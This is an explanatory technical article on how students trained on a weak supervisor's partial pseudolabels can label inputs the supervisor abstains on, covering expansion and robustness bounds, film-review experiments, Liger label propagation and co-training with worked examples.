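# How correct labels spread to inputs a weak supervisor cannot label

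## A supervisor that labels some inputs and abstains on the rest

Weak supervision trains a machine-learning model on labels that are cheap, incomplete and sometimes wrong. The usual alternative is to have people label every training example by hand, which is slow and requires experts for material such as medical images or scientific papers. In weak supervision, the labels come instead from a weak supervisor, which may be a hand-written rule, a small model, or a person with limited time or knowledge. These labels, called pseudolabels, are used to train a more capable model, the student. Training treats each pseudolabel as correct, although it may be wrong. The supervisor abstains on an input when it gives no label.

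Keyword rules are the simplest supervisors. *Label Augmentation with Reinforced Labeling for Weak Supervision* (2022) lists a rule that marks a YouTube comment as spam if it contains "check out" and abstains on every other comment. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presents a system for combining many such rules. In its biomedical example, each input is a sentence that mentions a chemical and a disease, and the task is to decide whether the chemical causes the disease. The rule looks for the word "causes" between the two. It outputs "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease comes first, and it abstains if the word is missing. According to Ratner and colleagues, such rules tend to be precise but label few inputs, while a model trained on their output can generalise beyond the rules.

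A small language model can supervise in the same way. We can sample ten answers from it to the same question, keep the most common one as the label if at least eight agree, and otherwise record an abstention. A person who has time to grade one-line answers but not essays does something similar. In all these examples, the unlabeled inputs differ systematically from the labeled ones. They are comments without "check out", questions to which the small model gives inconsistent answers, and long essays.

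Inputs with a pseudolabel form the covered set, S, and the rest form the uncovered set, T. *Cheap Learning* (2024), a study of low-cost text classification for social science, defines a rule's coverage as the percentage of data points it labels, so a rule with 60% coverage leaves 40% of the data in T. The student trains only on S, but its users will want labels for inputs in both sets.

For most of its history this was a labour-saving technique. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used it to study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer language models largely by reinforcing the outputs that human evaluators rate highly, which works when the evaluators can tell good outputs from bad ones. A model more capable than its evaluators might write a million lines of code that none of them can check. No such model was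 available to study, so the OpenAI team used a small model to supervise a large one. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019), GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. The supervised models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

In those main experiments, the small model labelled every training input, so T was empty. Burns and colleagues also describe easy-to-hard generalization, a variant in which the supervisor labels the easy examples reliably and the hard ones have no label. In that variant, T is the set of hard examples.

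### Two ways of doing better than the labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can improve on its supervisor. Pseudolabel correction occurs when the student is right more often than the supervisor on covered inputs, the ones the supervisor labels. Coverage expansion occurs when the student is right more often than guessing would be on uncovered inputs, where the supervisor abstains.

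Suppose a dataset has 1,000 inputs from two equally common classes. The supervisor labels 600 of them (S), 60 wrongly, and abstains on the other 400 (T). A student that copies the pseudolabels on S and guesses on T makes 60 errors on S and about 200 on T, an overall error rate of about 26%. Correcting the supervisor's mistakes could therefore remove up to 60 errors, and learning to label T could remove about 200.

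| Student | Errors on S | Errors on T | Error rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels, guesses on T | 60 | 200 | 26% |
| Corrects half of the wrong labels, guesses on T | 30 | 200 | 23% |
| Corrects every wrong label, guesses on T | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| Copies the labels, errs on 20% of T | 60 | 80 | 14% |
| Corrects half of the wrong labels, errs on 20% of T | 30 | 80 | 11% |

Halving the number of wrong labels lowers the overall error rate to 23%, while cutting the error on T to 20% lowers it to 14%. Even correcting every wrong label would not lower it that far if the student still guessed on T. The relative size of the two gains depends on coverage. With 900 covered inputs and the same error rates, halving the wrong labels would prevent 45 errors, and cutting the error on T to 20% would prevent only 30. Accuracy over all inputs doesn't show which of the two effects produced a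 gain, so a test of coverage expansion has to report the error on T separately.

### Why a missing label is a different problem from a wrong one

A wrong pseudolabel usually has correct ones near it. Suppose the spam rule marks the harmless comment "check out the solo at 2:10" as spam, while other rules mark dozens of comments about guitar solos as genuine. A student that groups comments by subject cannot easily fit the wrong label without also misclassifying similar comments, so it follows the majority and labels the comment genuine.

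Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, built a filter on this idea. They used a pretrained model to represent each text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. They linked each covered input to its 20 nearest neighbours, ranked the inputs by how well their pseudolabels agreed with those of the neighbours, and trained only on the best-ranked fraction. The ranking used no true labels, but they chose the fraction using a labelled validation set. Average accuracy rose in 61 of 70 combinations of dataset, student and method of merging rules, and the mean gain was 3.65 percentage points.

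A majority vote can also spread mistakes near the true boundary between two classes, where most of the pseudolabels in a neighbourhood may be wrong. The 2022 paper compared discarding suspect labels with replacing them with the neighbours' majority label, and replacement largely failed to help. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarises earlier theory as showing that the student matters too, because it inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

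An uncovered input has no pseudolabel to correct. Two students can give identical answers on S and opposite answers on T. If one errs on 20% of T, the other errs on 80% of it, but both fit the training labels equally well. If training is more likely to produce the better student, the reason must therefore be the student's features, its pretraining or the training method.

Two standard remedies for imperfect training data do not help here. One is importance weighting, which corrects a training sample that does not resemble the population of interest. It weights each example by how common such inputs are in the population divided by how common they are in the sample. If a medical sample contains too few women, each woman in it can count for several. If it contains none, no weights can fix it, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out. Inputs in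 T are missing from the training data in the same way, because S and T do not overlap. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the standard method works only when the training data cover the full range of the test data. Their extension handles cases where the training data fall short, but it uses validation data from the missing region, which here would mean labels on T.

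The other remedy is the theory of learning from noisy labels. In a simple version, every input of a given class has the same chance of being mislabeled, whatever its content, so a student with enough data can average out the errors. But a rule gives the same comment the same label every time and mislabels whole kinds of comment, so more data of the same sort brings more of the same errors. Burns and colleagues make a similar point about small models, whose errors depend on the input and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Lang and colleagues add that the label for any given input is simply right or wrong, with no chance involved, so even the more flexible noise models fit poorly. Models of label corruption also don't apply to inputs that were never labeled.

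Earlier theory for rule-based supervision specifically did not close this gap. The 2024 paper evaluates one published error bound for the case where the classes are equally common and the rule has the same coverage and error rate on each. The bound counts every uncovered input as an error and puts the error rate on S at 4a(1 − a), where a is the supervisor's error rate there. For the 1,000 inputs above, a is 0.1, so the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4, or 61.6%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for every input.

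### How a confidence threshold turns one problem into the other

Many supervisors do not abstain on their own. A small model answers nearly any question, so the developer has to decide which answers to keep, and can discard those below a confidence threshold. The remaining labels are more accurate, but each input that loses its label moves from S to T.

Suppose a threshold discards 200 of the 600 pseudolabels in the count above, including 40 of the 60 wrong ones. That leaves 400 covered inputs with 20 wrong labels, so label accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. The student that copies and guesses gets worse, since it now makes 20 errors on S and about 300 on T, or 32% overall. A student that errs on 20% of T stays at 14% overall, and one that errs on 10% of T improves from 10% to 8%. The break-even point is 20% because 40 of the 200 discarded labels were wrong, so discarding them helps only if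 the student errs on less than 20% of those inputs. This assumes that the student's error rate on T does not change with the threshold. In practice, cleaner labels may lower it, and losing the more difficult examples may raise it.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained large language models on a smaller model's answers to mathematics questions. They sampled ten answers to each question, used the share that agreed as the small model's confidence, and kept only the questions whose confidence passed a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. The large models' performance improved at first, then declined as the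 threshold rose further. Shi and colleagues conclude that filtering helps pseudolabel correction but can impair coverage expansion.

They then had the student label part of T itself. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a student with 70 billion parameters scored 75.20% after training on unfiltered labels and 80.28% after training on only the confident ones. The 80.28% student then answered the discarded questions, and a fresh copy of the original model, trained on the confident labels plus that student's confident answers, scored 81.50%. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from filtering, while recovering discarded questions added 1.22 points.

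More recently, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built a filter by training a small network to estimate from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. In one test, they set the threshold so that at most about 10% of the retained labels should be wrong, and the filter kept only 16.1% of the pool. In a separate experiment on chess puzzles, with the number of training puzzles held fixed, the filter tended to select puzzles with lower difficulty ratings. The largest student still solved 44.1% of the test puzzles after training on the filtered set, compared with 38.1% after training on randomly chosen puzzles and 35.9% after training on random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the filtered set. Easier puzzles alone therefore did not help a student of that size, and the cleaner labels more than made up for the missing hard puzzles.

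### What links an uncovered input to a covered one

A student that is reliably right on T, the uncovered inputs, must be treating them like covered ones in some useful respect. For example, the spam rule abstains on "Subscribe to my page" because it does not contain "check out". A student that has learned to recognise self-promotion will group this comment with "check out my channel" and correctly label it spam. But the comments that the rule marks as spam might also be shorter than the rest. A student that sorts by length would then fit the same training labels but wrongly label "great song!" as spam too. To explain a case of coverage expansion, we therefore need to know which similarity between covered and uncovered inputs the student relies on, and whether that similarity predicts the correct label.

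Lang and colleagues use three ideas to make the question precise. The neighbourhood of an input is the set of inputs that count as similar to it, such as the paraphrases of a text, or all texts within a certain distance of it in a model's representation. A student is robust if it gives an input the same label as all, or most, of its neighbours. Data has the expansion property if every large enough set of inputs in one region has neighbours that make up a large enough share of another region.

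The 2024 paper combines expansion and robustness to prove a formal bound on the student's error on T. Suppose the student is wrong about a large group of uncovered inputs. By expansion, that group has many covered neighbours that belong to the same true class and have correct pseudolabels. By robustness, the student gives those neighbours the same wrong answer. It then disagrees with many of its training labels, which training penalizes. A student that is robust and fits its labels well can therefore be wrong about only a small part of T.

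The argument works only if neighbouring inputs share a true label. Paraphrases of a spam comment are nearly always spam, so they can be treated as its neighbours. Comments of the same length often are not spam. If they were treated as neighbours, a perfectly robust student would give them all the same label, so it would label "great song!" as spam whenever it gave that label to a spam comment of equal length.

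## Film reviews labelled by a two-word rule

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on IMDb, a public collection of 50,000 film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The supervisor was a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and abstains on a tie. Most reviews contain neither word, so the rule labels only about 6% of them. Of the 25,000 training reviews, about 1,500 belong to S and the rest to T.

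The rule correctly labels about 89.5% of the covered negative reviews but only 67.1% of the covered positive ones. It might mislabel a favourable review that praises a horrible villain, or an unfavourable one that calls the film "an incredible burden".

### Two students trained on the same labels

Lang and colleagues trained two kinds of student on the covered reviews. The first takes word counts as input. It gives each word a weight and labels a review by the total weight of its words. The second uses SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and labels a review by a weighted sum of those numbers. Both students are linear classifiers, so they differ mainly in their features.

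| Accuracy on | Covered negative | Covered positive | Uncovered negative | Uncovered positive | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reviews | 4% | 2% | 46% | 48% | 100% |
| Rule | 89.5% | 67.1% | abstains | abstains | – |
| Word-count student | 89.5% | 67.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5% | 69.1% | 85.8% | 74.9% | 81.8% |

The word-count student reproduced the rule and learned nothing about T. It can fit every training label with a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on all other words. No training error then remains to change the weights on words such as "boring" or "moving". Every review with neither of the two words therefore gets the same total, and the student labelled all such reviews negative. A word-count student trained on true labels reached 84.9%, so word counts can be useful features.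 Lang and colleagues note that the training procedure also matters. For example, a penalty on large weights would favour students that spread the weight over words that often appear with those two.

A linear classifier on SentenceBERT features can't easily isolate two words, because the features describe the meaning of the whole text. The direction that best separates "incredible" reviews from "horrible" ones is largely the direction from praise to complaint, which also separates reviews that contain neither word. Averaged over five training runs, this student labelled about 80% of T correctly. Its overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for a student of the same kind trained on true labels. Lang and colleagues left the training settings untuned and used the rule's own labels to decide when to stop, so true labels did not help the student indirectly either.

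The gains on S were less even. The student cut the error rate on covered negative reviews from 10.5% to 4.5%. On covered positive reviews it gained two points on average, but in the worst of the five runs it was less accurate than the rule. It therefore learned to label uncovered positive reviews without reliably correcting the covered ones. Lang and colleagues prove a separate theorem for pseudolabel correction. It limits the error to 5% on covered negative reviews and 37% on covered positive ones. Only the first limit is below the rule's error rate, which is consistent with the uneven gains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) later applied the correction theorem to a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The theorem gave an error bound of 0.32, and the observed error was 0.17.

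### An earlier bound that ignores the student's features

The error bound that counts every uncovered input as a mistake comes from *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for combining rules. The bound adds the student's error on labels drawn from the probabilities that the rules imply to a second term, which measures how far those probabilities are from the truth, summed over the two classes.

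When the two-word rule abstains, it implies a probability of about 1/2 for each class. If the review is in fact positive, the true probabilities are 1 and 0. The two gaps of 1/2 add up to 1, as much as a certain error would contribute. The rule leaves 94% of the reviews uncovered, so the bound is at least 0.94 for any student. The actual error rates were 50% for the word-count student and 18% for the SentenceBERT student, although the second term of the bound is the same for both.

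A theorem can distinguish these students only if it accounts for how they treat similar inputs. An earlier result on image classifiers trained on their own labels does this, but adapting it to this kind of rule would require coverage of at least two thirds.

### Neighbours, expansion and robustness

N(x) is the neighbourhood of an input x. Lang and colleagues allow any symmetric definition of neighbourhood, meaning that if one text is a neighbour of another, the second is a neighbour of the first. N(U) contains all the neighbours of the inputs in a set U. In the film experiment, the neighbours of a review are the texts that a paraphrasing model can produce from it without changing its true class.

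Paraphrases can connect reviews that the rule treats differently. The rule wrongly labels "Watching it was an incredible burden" as positive. If "incredible" is removed, the rule gives the sentence no label. If "incredible" is replaced with "horrible", the rule correctly labels the sentence as negative.

Expansion measures how widely such connections spread. Let P(U | B) be the share of set B that belongs to U. A set B has (c, q)-expansion to a set A if every subset U of B with P(U | B) > q satisfies

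P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

If c is 0.75 and q is 0.01, any group that makes up 20% of B must have neighbours that make up more than 15% of A. Groups of 1% or less are exempt. For the theorem, the condition only has to hold for the groups of reviews that a student of the given type can produce, namely its mistakes and its correct answers at inputs where it is robust.

Robustness comes in a strict and an average form. For a student f, define

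r(f, x) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ in N(x)),

the probability that a random neighbour of x gets a different label from x. The student is strictly robust at x if this probability is zero. It is η-robust at x if the probability is at most η. It is robust on average if the mean of r over all inputs is small, say at most γ. A standard result, Markov's inequality, then implies that r exceeds η on at most a share γ/η of the inputs. If 2% of paraphrases get a different label on average, for instance, at most 20% of reviews can have more than 10% of their paraphrases labelled differently.

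### How disagreement with the rule limits the error on T

The proof treats each class separately. For the positive class, let S and T now stand for the covered and uncovered positive reviews only. Let a be the share of S that the rule mislabels, and d the share of S on which the student disagrees with the rule.

The student is strictly robust and wrong on a share u of T, strictly robust and right on a share v, and not strictly robust on the remaining share n, so u + v + n = 1. Let c₁ be the expansion constant from T to the correctly labelled reviews in S, and c₂ the constant from T to the wrongly labelled ones.

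The robust mistakes are positive reviews that the student labels negative. By expansion, their neighbours make up at least a fraction c₁u of the correctly labelled reviews in S. By robustness, the student labels those neighbours negative too. The rule correctly labelled them positive, so the student's labels differ from the rule's on all of them. Correctly labelled reviews are a fraction 1 − a of S, so the two sets of labels differ on at least (1 − a)c₁u of S.

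The student's robust correct answers also produce disagreement. Their neighbours make up at least c₂v of the reviews in S that the rule has wrongly labelled negative. The student calls these positive, so it contradicts the rule here too, on at least ac₂v of S. No review is both correctly and wrongly labelled, so the two amounts can be added:

d ≥ (1 − a)c₁u + ac₂v.

Replacing v with 1 − n − u and solving for u gives

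u ≤ (d − c₂a + c₂an) / (c₁(1 − a) − c₂a),

provided the denominator is positive. The student's total error on T is at most u + n, since at worst it is wrong on every review where it is not robust.

The threshold q adds two special cases. If u is at most q, the mistakes need not expand, but the error is then at most q + n anyway. If v is at most q, the correct answers need not expand, and the student could be wrong about nearly all of T. The theorem rules this out by requiring that d + n be less than c₁(1 − q − a). The student must fit the rule's labels fairly well and be robust on most of T. The result, which Lang and colleagues call Theorem B.2, is

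error on T ≤ n + max(q, (d − c₂a + c₂an) / (c₁(1 − a) − c₂a)).

Their main coverage result, Theorem 4.2, is the special case in which both constants equal c:

error on T ≤ (1 + a/(1 − 2a))n + max(q, (d − ca) / (c(1 − 2a))).

If c is 1 and both q and n are 0, this reduces to (d − a)/(1 − 2a), an older result for inputs with two independent descriptions, such as a web page's text and the text of links to it.

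A one-sided version, Theorem B.3, uses only the student's mistakes. Dropping the term for correct answers leaves d ≥ (1 − a)c₁u, so

error on T ≤ n + max(q, d / (c₁(1 − a))).

This version assumes less about the data but gives a looser bound, because it treats all disagreement with the rule as a possible sign of mistakes on T. Even a perfect student would disagree with the rule on a fraction a of S, and the two-sided version subtracts that disagreement.

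### The bounds for the film reviews

The table lists the measured quantities for the SentenceBERT student and the bounds that follow from them. The one-sided bounds are calculated from the rounded figures, with q and n set to zero.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error rate on S (a) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule on S (d) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Expansion from T to correctly labelled reviews (c₁) | 0.16 | 0.75 |
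| Expansion from T to wrongly labelled reviews (c₂) | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-sided bound on the error on T | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Two-sided bound reported by Lang and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Worst observed error on T in five runs | 0.16 | 0.29 |

For positive reviews, the two-sided bound is (0.29 − 0.55 × 0.33)/(0.75 × 0.67 − 0.55 × 0.33), which is about 0.109/0.321, or 0.34. The reported 0.33 presumably comes from unrounded inputs. The one-sided bound is 0.29/(0.75 × 0.67), or 0.58, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so only the two-sided bound guarantees that the student has learned something about T.

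The figure for negative reviews is more sensitive to rounding because its numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers. The numerator, 0.12 − 0.98 × 0.11, is about 0.012 and the denominator is about 0.035, which gives a ratio of 0.35 rather than the reported 0.37. A value of d that rounds to 0.12 could lie between 0.115 and 0.125, and over that range the bound moves from 0.21 to 0.50.

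The bound also falls when the student agrees with the rule, even where the rule is wrong. A student that labelled every positive review correctly would disagree with the rule on 33% of the covered ones. With d = 0.33 and the same constants, the formula gives a bound of 0.46, although this student's error would be zero. The actual student has a lower bound, 0.33, partly because the student copies some of the rule's mistakes.

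### Reviews on which the student is not robust

Lang and colleagues explain in their appendix that they left the non-robust reviews out of the reported bounds because they wanted to test for expansion. In the notation above, they set n to zero. The true bounds are higher if any uncovered review has a paraphrase that gets a different label.

By the exact formula from the proof, each percentage point of non-robust reviews adds about 1.6 points to the bound for positive reviews and about 4.1 points for negative ones. The simplified coefficient printed in Theorem B.2 is not usable for the negative class, where it is below zero. The condition on d + n is also much tighter for negative reviews. When q is zero, the two-sided bound applies only up to an n of about 21% for positive reviews and about 2% for negative ones.

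This omission matters because robustness distinguishes the two students. The word-count student never disagrees with the rule, so its d is zero. If we also set n to zero, the formula limits its error on T to q, which is nearly zero, but the student mislabels every uncovered positive review. This doesn't contradict the full theorem, because the student is far from robust. Inserting "incredible" into a favourable review changes its answer from negative to positive. The reported figures of 0.33 and 0.37 are evidence that the reviews expand, but they are not complete upper bounds on the SentenceBERT student's error.

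### Students that are robust only on average

A single odd paraphrase is enough to break strict robustness, which earlier expansion theorems generally required on most inputs. Lang and colleagues relax this requirement by allowing the student to label a share η of each review's neighbours differently from the review itself.

The relaxation creates a problem when coverage is low. Most paraphrases of an uncovered review contain neither "incredible" nor "horrible", so the word-count student gives nearly all of them the same label and can count as η-robust for a fairly small η. But the few it labels differently are the covered paraphrases, the only ones through which the training labels could influence T.

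Lang and colleagues deal with this by strengthening expansion. They draw a graph that joins neighbouring inputs and weight each link by the product of the two inputs' probabilities. The size of the η-robust neighbourhood of U in A is the smallest share of A contained in any set of inputs that keeps at least a fraction 1 − η of the link weight attached to U. Robust expansion requires this size, rather than P(N(U) | A), to exceed c · P(U | B).

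If covered paraphrases carry less than a share η of the link weight, a set can leave them all out and still meet the requirement. The robust neighbourhood then has size zero, so robust expansion fails. If robust expansion holds, the proof works as before. An η-robust student agrees with enough of its neighbours that those neighbours must make up a sizeable part of S. However, the constants in the table measure ordinary expansion, which a few low-weight links can inflate, so they don't show that the film reviews satisfy the stronger condition.

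### Why the constants require true labels

Computing these bounds requires the reviews' true labels as well as the rule's, both to divide T into positive and negative reviews and to separate the student's mistakes from its correct answers. The neighbourhoods also depend on true labels, because a paraphrase that changes a review's class does not count. To discard such paraphrases, Lang and colleagues used a classifier in place of the true labels. It was trained on true labels and had an error rate of 10.6%.

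They also estimated the constants heuristically, because finding the group of reviews that expands least is computationally intractable. They took the smallest values among the groups that five trained students produced. Another student of the same type might make mistakes on a group that expands less, and the bound for that student would be weaker.

With a labelled sample of T, we could estimate the constants, but we could also measure the student's error on it directly. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why a student succeeded than for certifying a student before anyone has checked it. This limitation would matter most on tasks no human can evaluate.

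The theorem identifies which differences between S and T are harmless. Expansion can hold even when S and T have different distributions. The film reviews in S and T, for example, differ systematically in vocabulary, yet the student can still label most of T. Shi and colleagues, whose filtering experiments used the theorem's two kinds of gain, instead describe the improvement as depending on S and T having similar distributions.

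### Copying labels to nearby inputs

A developer can also spread the labels explicitly, before training any student. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents Liger, a system that does this using embeddings, which are a pretrained model's representations of the inputs. When a rule abstains on an input, Liger finds the nearest input that the rule does label, and copies that label only if the two inputs are within a chosen radius r of each other. Liger also divides the embedding space into parts and estimates each rule's accuracy in each part to weight the rules' votes.

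Chen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the accuracy of the copied labels. They measure accuracy as the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong, so guessing scores 0 and a rule that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. If s is the rule's score on the inputs it originally labelled, its score on the newly labelled ones is at least

s − (1 + β)M(r).

Here M(r) is an upper bound on the probability that a covered input has an uncovered input with a different true label within distance r. The term β is the rule's score near places where the true label changes. Suppose s and β are both 0.8. If M(r) is 0.1, the copied labels score at least 0.62, so at least 81% of them are right. If M(r) is 0.3, the guaranteed share of right labels falls to 63%.

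A second theorem converts this score into a reduction in uncertainty. Suppose Liger extends one rule to a share p of all inputs, on which the other rules already give the right label with probability π. The remaining uncertainty about the true labels, measured as entropy, then falls by at least

2p(1 − π)² × (score of the copied labels)²,

as long as the copied labels are better than guesses. With p = 0.4 and π = 0.5, a score of 0.62 guarantees a reduction of 0.077, while a score of 0.26 guarantees only 0.014. A larger radius therefore has a cost. It labels more inputs, but it also raises M(r), because distant inputs are more likely to belong to another class.

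Chen and colleagues tested Liger on six tasks. They used embeddings from GPT-3 for text and, for video, embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The figures below are accuracies for the spam and weather tasks and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the other four.

| Task | Rules alone | Rules with copied labels | Full Liger | Increase in coverage (points) |
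|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments | 83.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 |
| Sentiment of tweets about weather | 78.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 90.2 |
| Married couples in news articles | 47.0 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 12.1 |
| Basketball videos | 27.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 8.3 |
| Commercials in TV news | 88.4 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 18.8 |
| Tennis rallies | 82.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 32.5 |

Copying labels improved the score on every task, by 13.1 points on average. Basketball accounted for more than half of the total gain, and without it the average gain was 7.3 points. Estimating accuracy separately in each part of the space, without copying labels, added only 3.8 points on average and lowered the scores for basketball and tennis. These scores cover the whole test set, so they don't measure how accurate the copied labels were on the newly covered inputs.

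The paper also compares Liger with a linear classifier, similar to the SentenceBERT student, trained on the same embeddings and the rules' labels. Liger did better on five of the six tasks and slightly worse on tennis. However, the paper's theorems apply to the labels Liger copies across a given dataset, while those of Lang and colleagues apply to a student trained on the original labels.

Both approaches rely on knowledge of T. M(r) depends on the true labels of uncovered inputs, and Chen and colleagues used a small set of labelled examples to choose the radii. The choice of embedding also matters. On the basketball task, they compared CLIP with two other image networks and with raw pixels. True labels changed least between nearby inputs under CLIP, which also produced the best score.

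In the task of finding married couples, an embedding of the sentence alone omits the difference that determines the label. A sentence that names several people appears in the data several times, once for each pair, and the correct answer depends on the pair. If GPT-3 embeds only the sentence, all the copies get the same embedding even when their true labels differ, so even a very small radius cannot separate them. Chen and colleagues added a question asking whether the two people in the pair were spouses. Liger's F1 score was 48.5 without the question, 50.2 with the question before the sentence, and 52.2 with the question after it.

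## Web pages described in two ways

In the film and Liger experiments, a pretrained model determined which texts counted as similar. Co-training, an older method, needs no pretrained model but does need two separate descriptions of each input. Blum and Mitchell introduced it for web pages in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). We can recognise a university course page from its own text, which might mention "handouts", or from the links that point to it, which might read "CS 314".

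Suppose a supervisor reads only the text of each page, labels some pages, and abstains on the rest. A student that reads only the links to each page then trains on those labels. The student does not get the page text, so it cannot copy a rule about the word "handouts" as the word-count student copied the film rule. It has to find link words that correlate with the supervisor's labels, and those words may also appear in links to pages on which the supervisor abstained. In practice, the two classifiers supervise each other, and neither has to be stronger.

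### An experiment with twelve labelled pages

Blum and Mitchell collected 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. Course home pages made up 22% of them. In each of five trials, they set aside 263 pages for testing, gave the classifiers the true labels of three course pages and nine other pages, and left the remaining 776 unlabeled.

One classifier trained on the words on each page, and another trained on the words in links to it. In each round, each classifier labelled the one new page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. Both classifiers then trained again on the enlarged set. Thirty rounds added 240 labels. A combined classifier multiplied the probabilities from the two.

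| Error rate on test pages | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| After co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

A classifier that never predicts "course page" has an error rate of 22%. Co-training roughly halved the error rates of the page-word and combined classifiers, but it lowered the link-word classifier's error rate by only 0.8 percentage points, or about two pages per test set. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links may contain too few words to identify course pages accurately. They describe the results as preliminary because the data came from one dataset and covered one category of page.

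The twelve labelled pages were drawn at random within each class, so at the start they did not differ systematically from the unlabelled ones. They began to differ once the classifiers added the pages they were most confident about. Blum and Mitchell got better results when the classifiers chose from a random pool of 75 pages than from all the unlabelled pages, presumably because the smaller pool forced them to pick more typical pages.

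Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) applied co-training to newer models in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*. They used it to improve a prompted language model with unlabeled data while training a smaller model for the same task.

### Why links to covered and uncovered pages look alike

Blum and Mitchell's theory assumes that each description is enough to determine the class, and that the two descriptions are conditionally independent given the class. If x₁ is the page text, x₂ the link text and y the class, this means

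P(x₁, x₂ | y) = P(x₁ | y) · P(x₂ | y).

For example, course pages that mention "handouts" must be exactly as likely as other course pages to have a link that reads "CS 314".

The supervisor decides from x₁ alone whether to label a page and which label to give, so within a class its decision is independent of the wording of the links. Links to course pages therefore have the same distribution in S as in T, even though the two sets contain different pages. The student uses only the links, so its error rate on course pages is the same in both sets.

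Independence also lets the theory of noisy labels apply, although that theory fits most rules badly. The supervisor's errors depend only on the page text, which the student is not given, so based on the links alone, every course page is equally likely to have a wrong label.

An exact formula follows for two classes. Among covered pages of one class, let a be the supervisor's error rate, e the student's error rate, and d the rate at which they disagree. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

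d = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)a, which gives e = (d − a)/(1 − 2a).

If a is 0.20 and d is 0.26, the student's error rate is 0.06/0.60, or 0.10, on both covered and uncovered pages. With more than two classes, the student and the weak supervisor can give different wrong labels to the same page, so the formula becomes an upper bound.

When independence holds, a perfect student disagrees with the supervisor as rarely as any student can, so fitting the pseudolabels as closely as possible leads to the right answers. The word-count student had no such guarantee because its input included the words that the film rule used.

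The general theorem of Lang and colleagues includes this older result as the case c = 1 and q = 0. To prove that independence yields those values, they define the neighbours of a page as all pages with the same link text. A student that reads only links gives them all the same label, so it is strictly robust everywhere. Suppose it mislabels 10% of the uncovered course pages. By independence, the link texts of those pages also occur on 10% of the correctly labelled covered course pages and on 10% of the wrongly labelled ones. The neighbours make up the same share of each covered group as the mislabelled pages do of the uncovered course pages, so c is 1. This holds for mislabelled groups of any size, so q is 0. The constants measured for the film reviews were all below 1.

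Independence would also let a developer put an upper bound on a classifier's error rate without any true labels. In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) derive such bounds from how often two classifiers agree on unlabeled data, and allow the classifiers to abstain. In the simplest case, both classifiers label every page, and each is wrong less than half the time within each class. Neither classifier's error rate can then exceed the rate at which the two disagree, so if they disagree on 8% of pages, each is wrong on at most 8%.

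Blum and Mitchell doubt that real pages meet the condition. Different people usually write a page and the links to it, which makes independence somewhat plausible, but independence would also make learning implausibly easy. Suppose "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, 60% of those are course pages, and course pages make up 22% of all pages. The word then appears on 27% of course pages and 5% of the others. Under independence, these two rates still hold among pages with any given link text. Given enough unlabeled pages, a student could work out the class of every link text by counting how often "handouts" appears on the pages it links to, starting from one weak clue and no labeled pages.

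### Coverage that grows in rounds

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replace independence with a weaker condition. Their classifiers either label a page confidently as a course page or abstain. Let A₁ be the page texts about which one classifier is confident, and A₂ the link texts about which the other is. Counting only true course pages, the data is ε-expanding if every choice of A₁ and A₂ satisfies

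P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)].

Each classifier can provide new labels for the other only on pages where it is confident and the other is not. If there are no such pages, coverage stops growing. The general theorem for the film reviews requires uncovered inputs to have covered neighbours from the start. Here, a page far from the first labelled ones can still receive a label through a chain of intermediate pages.

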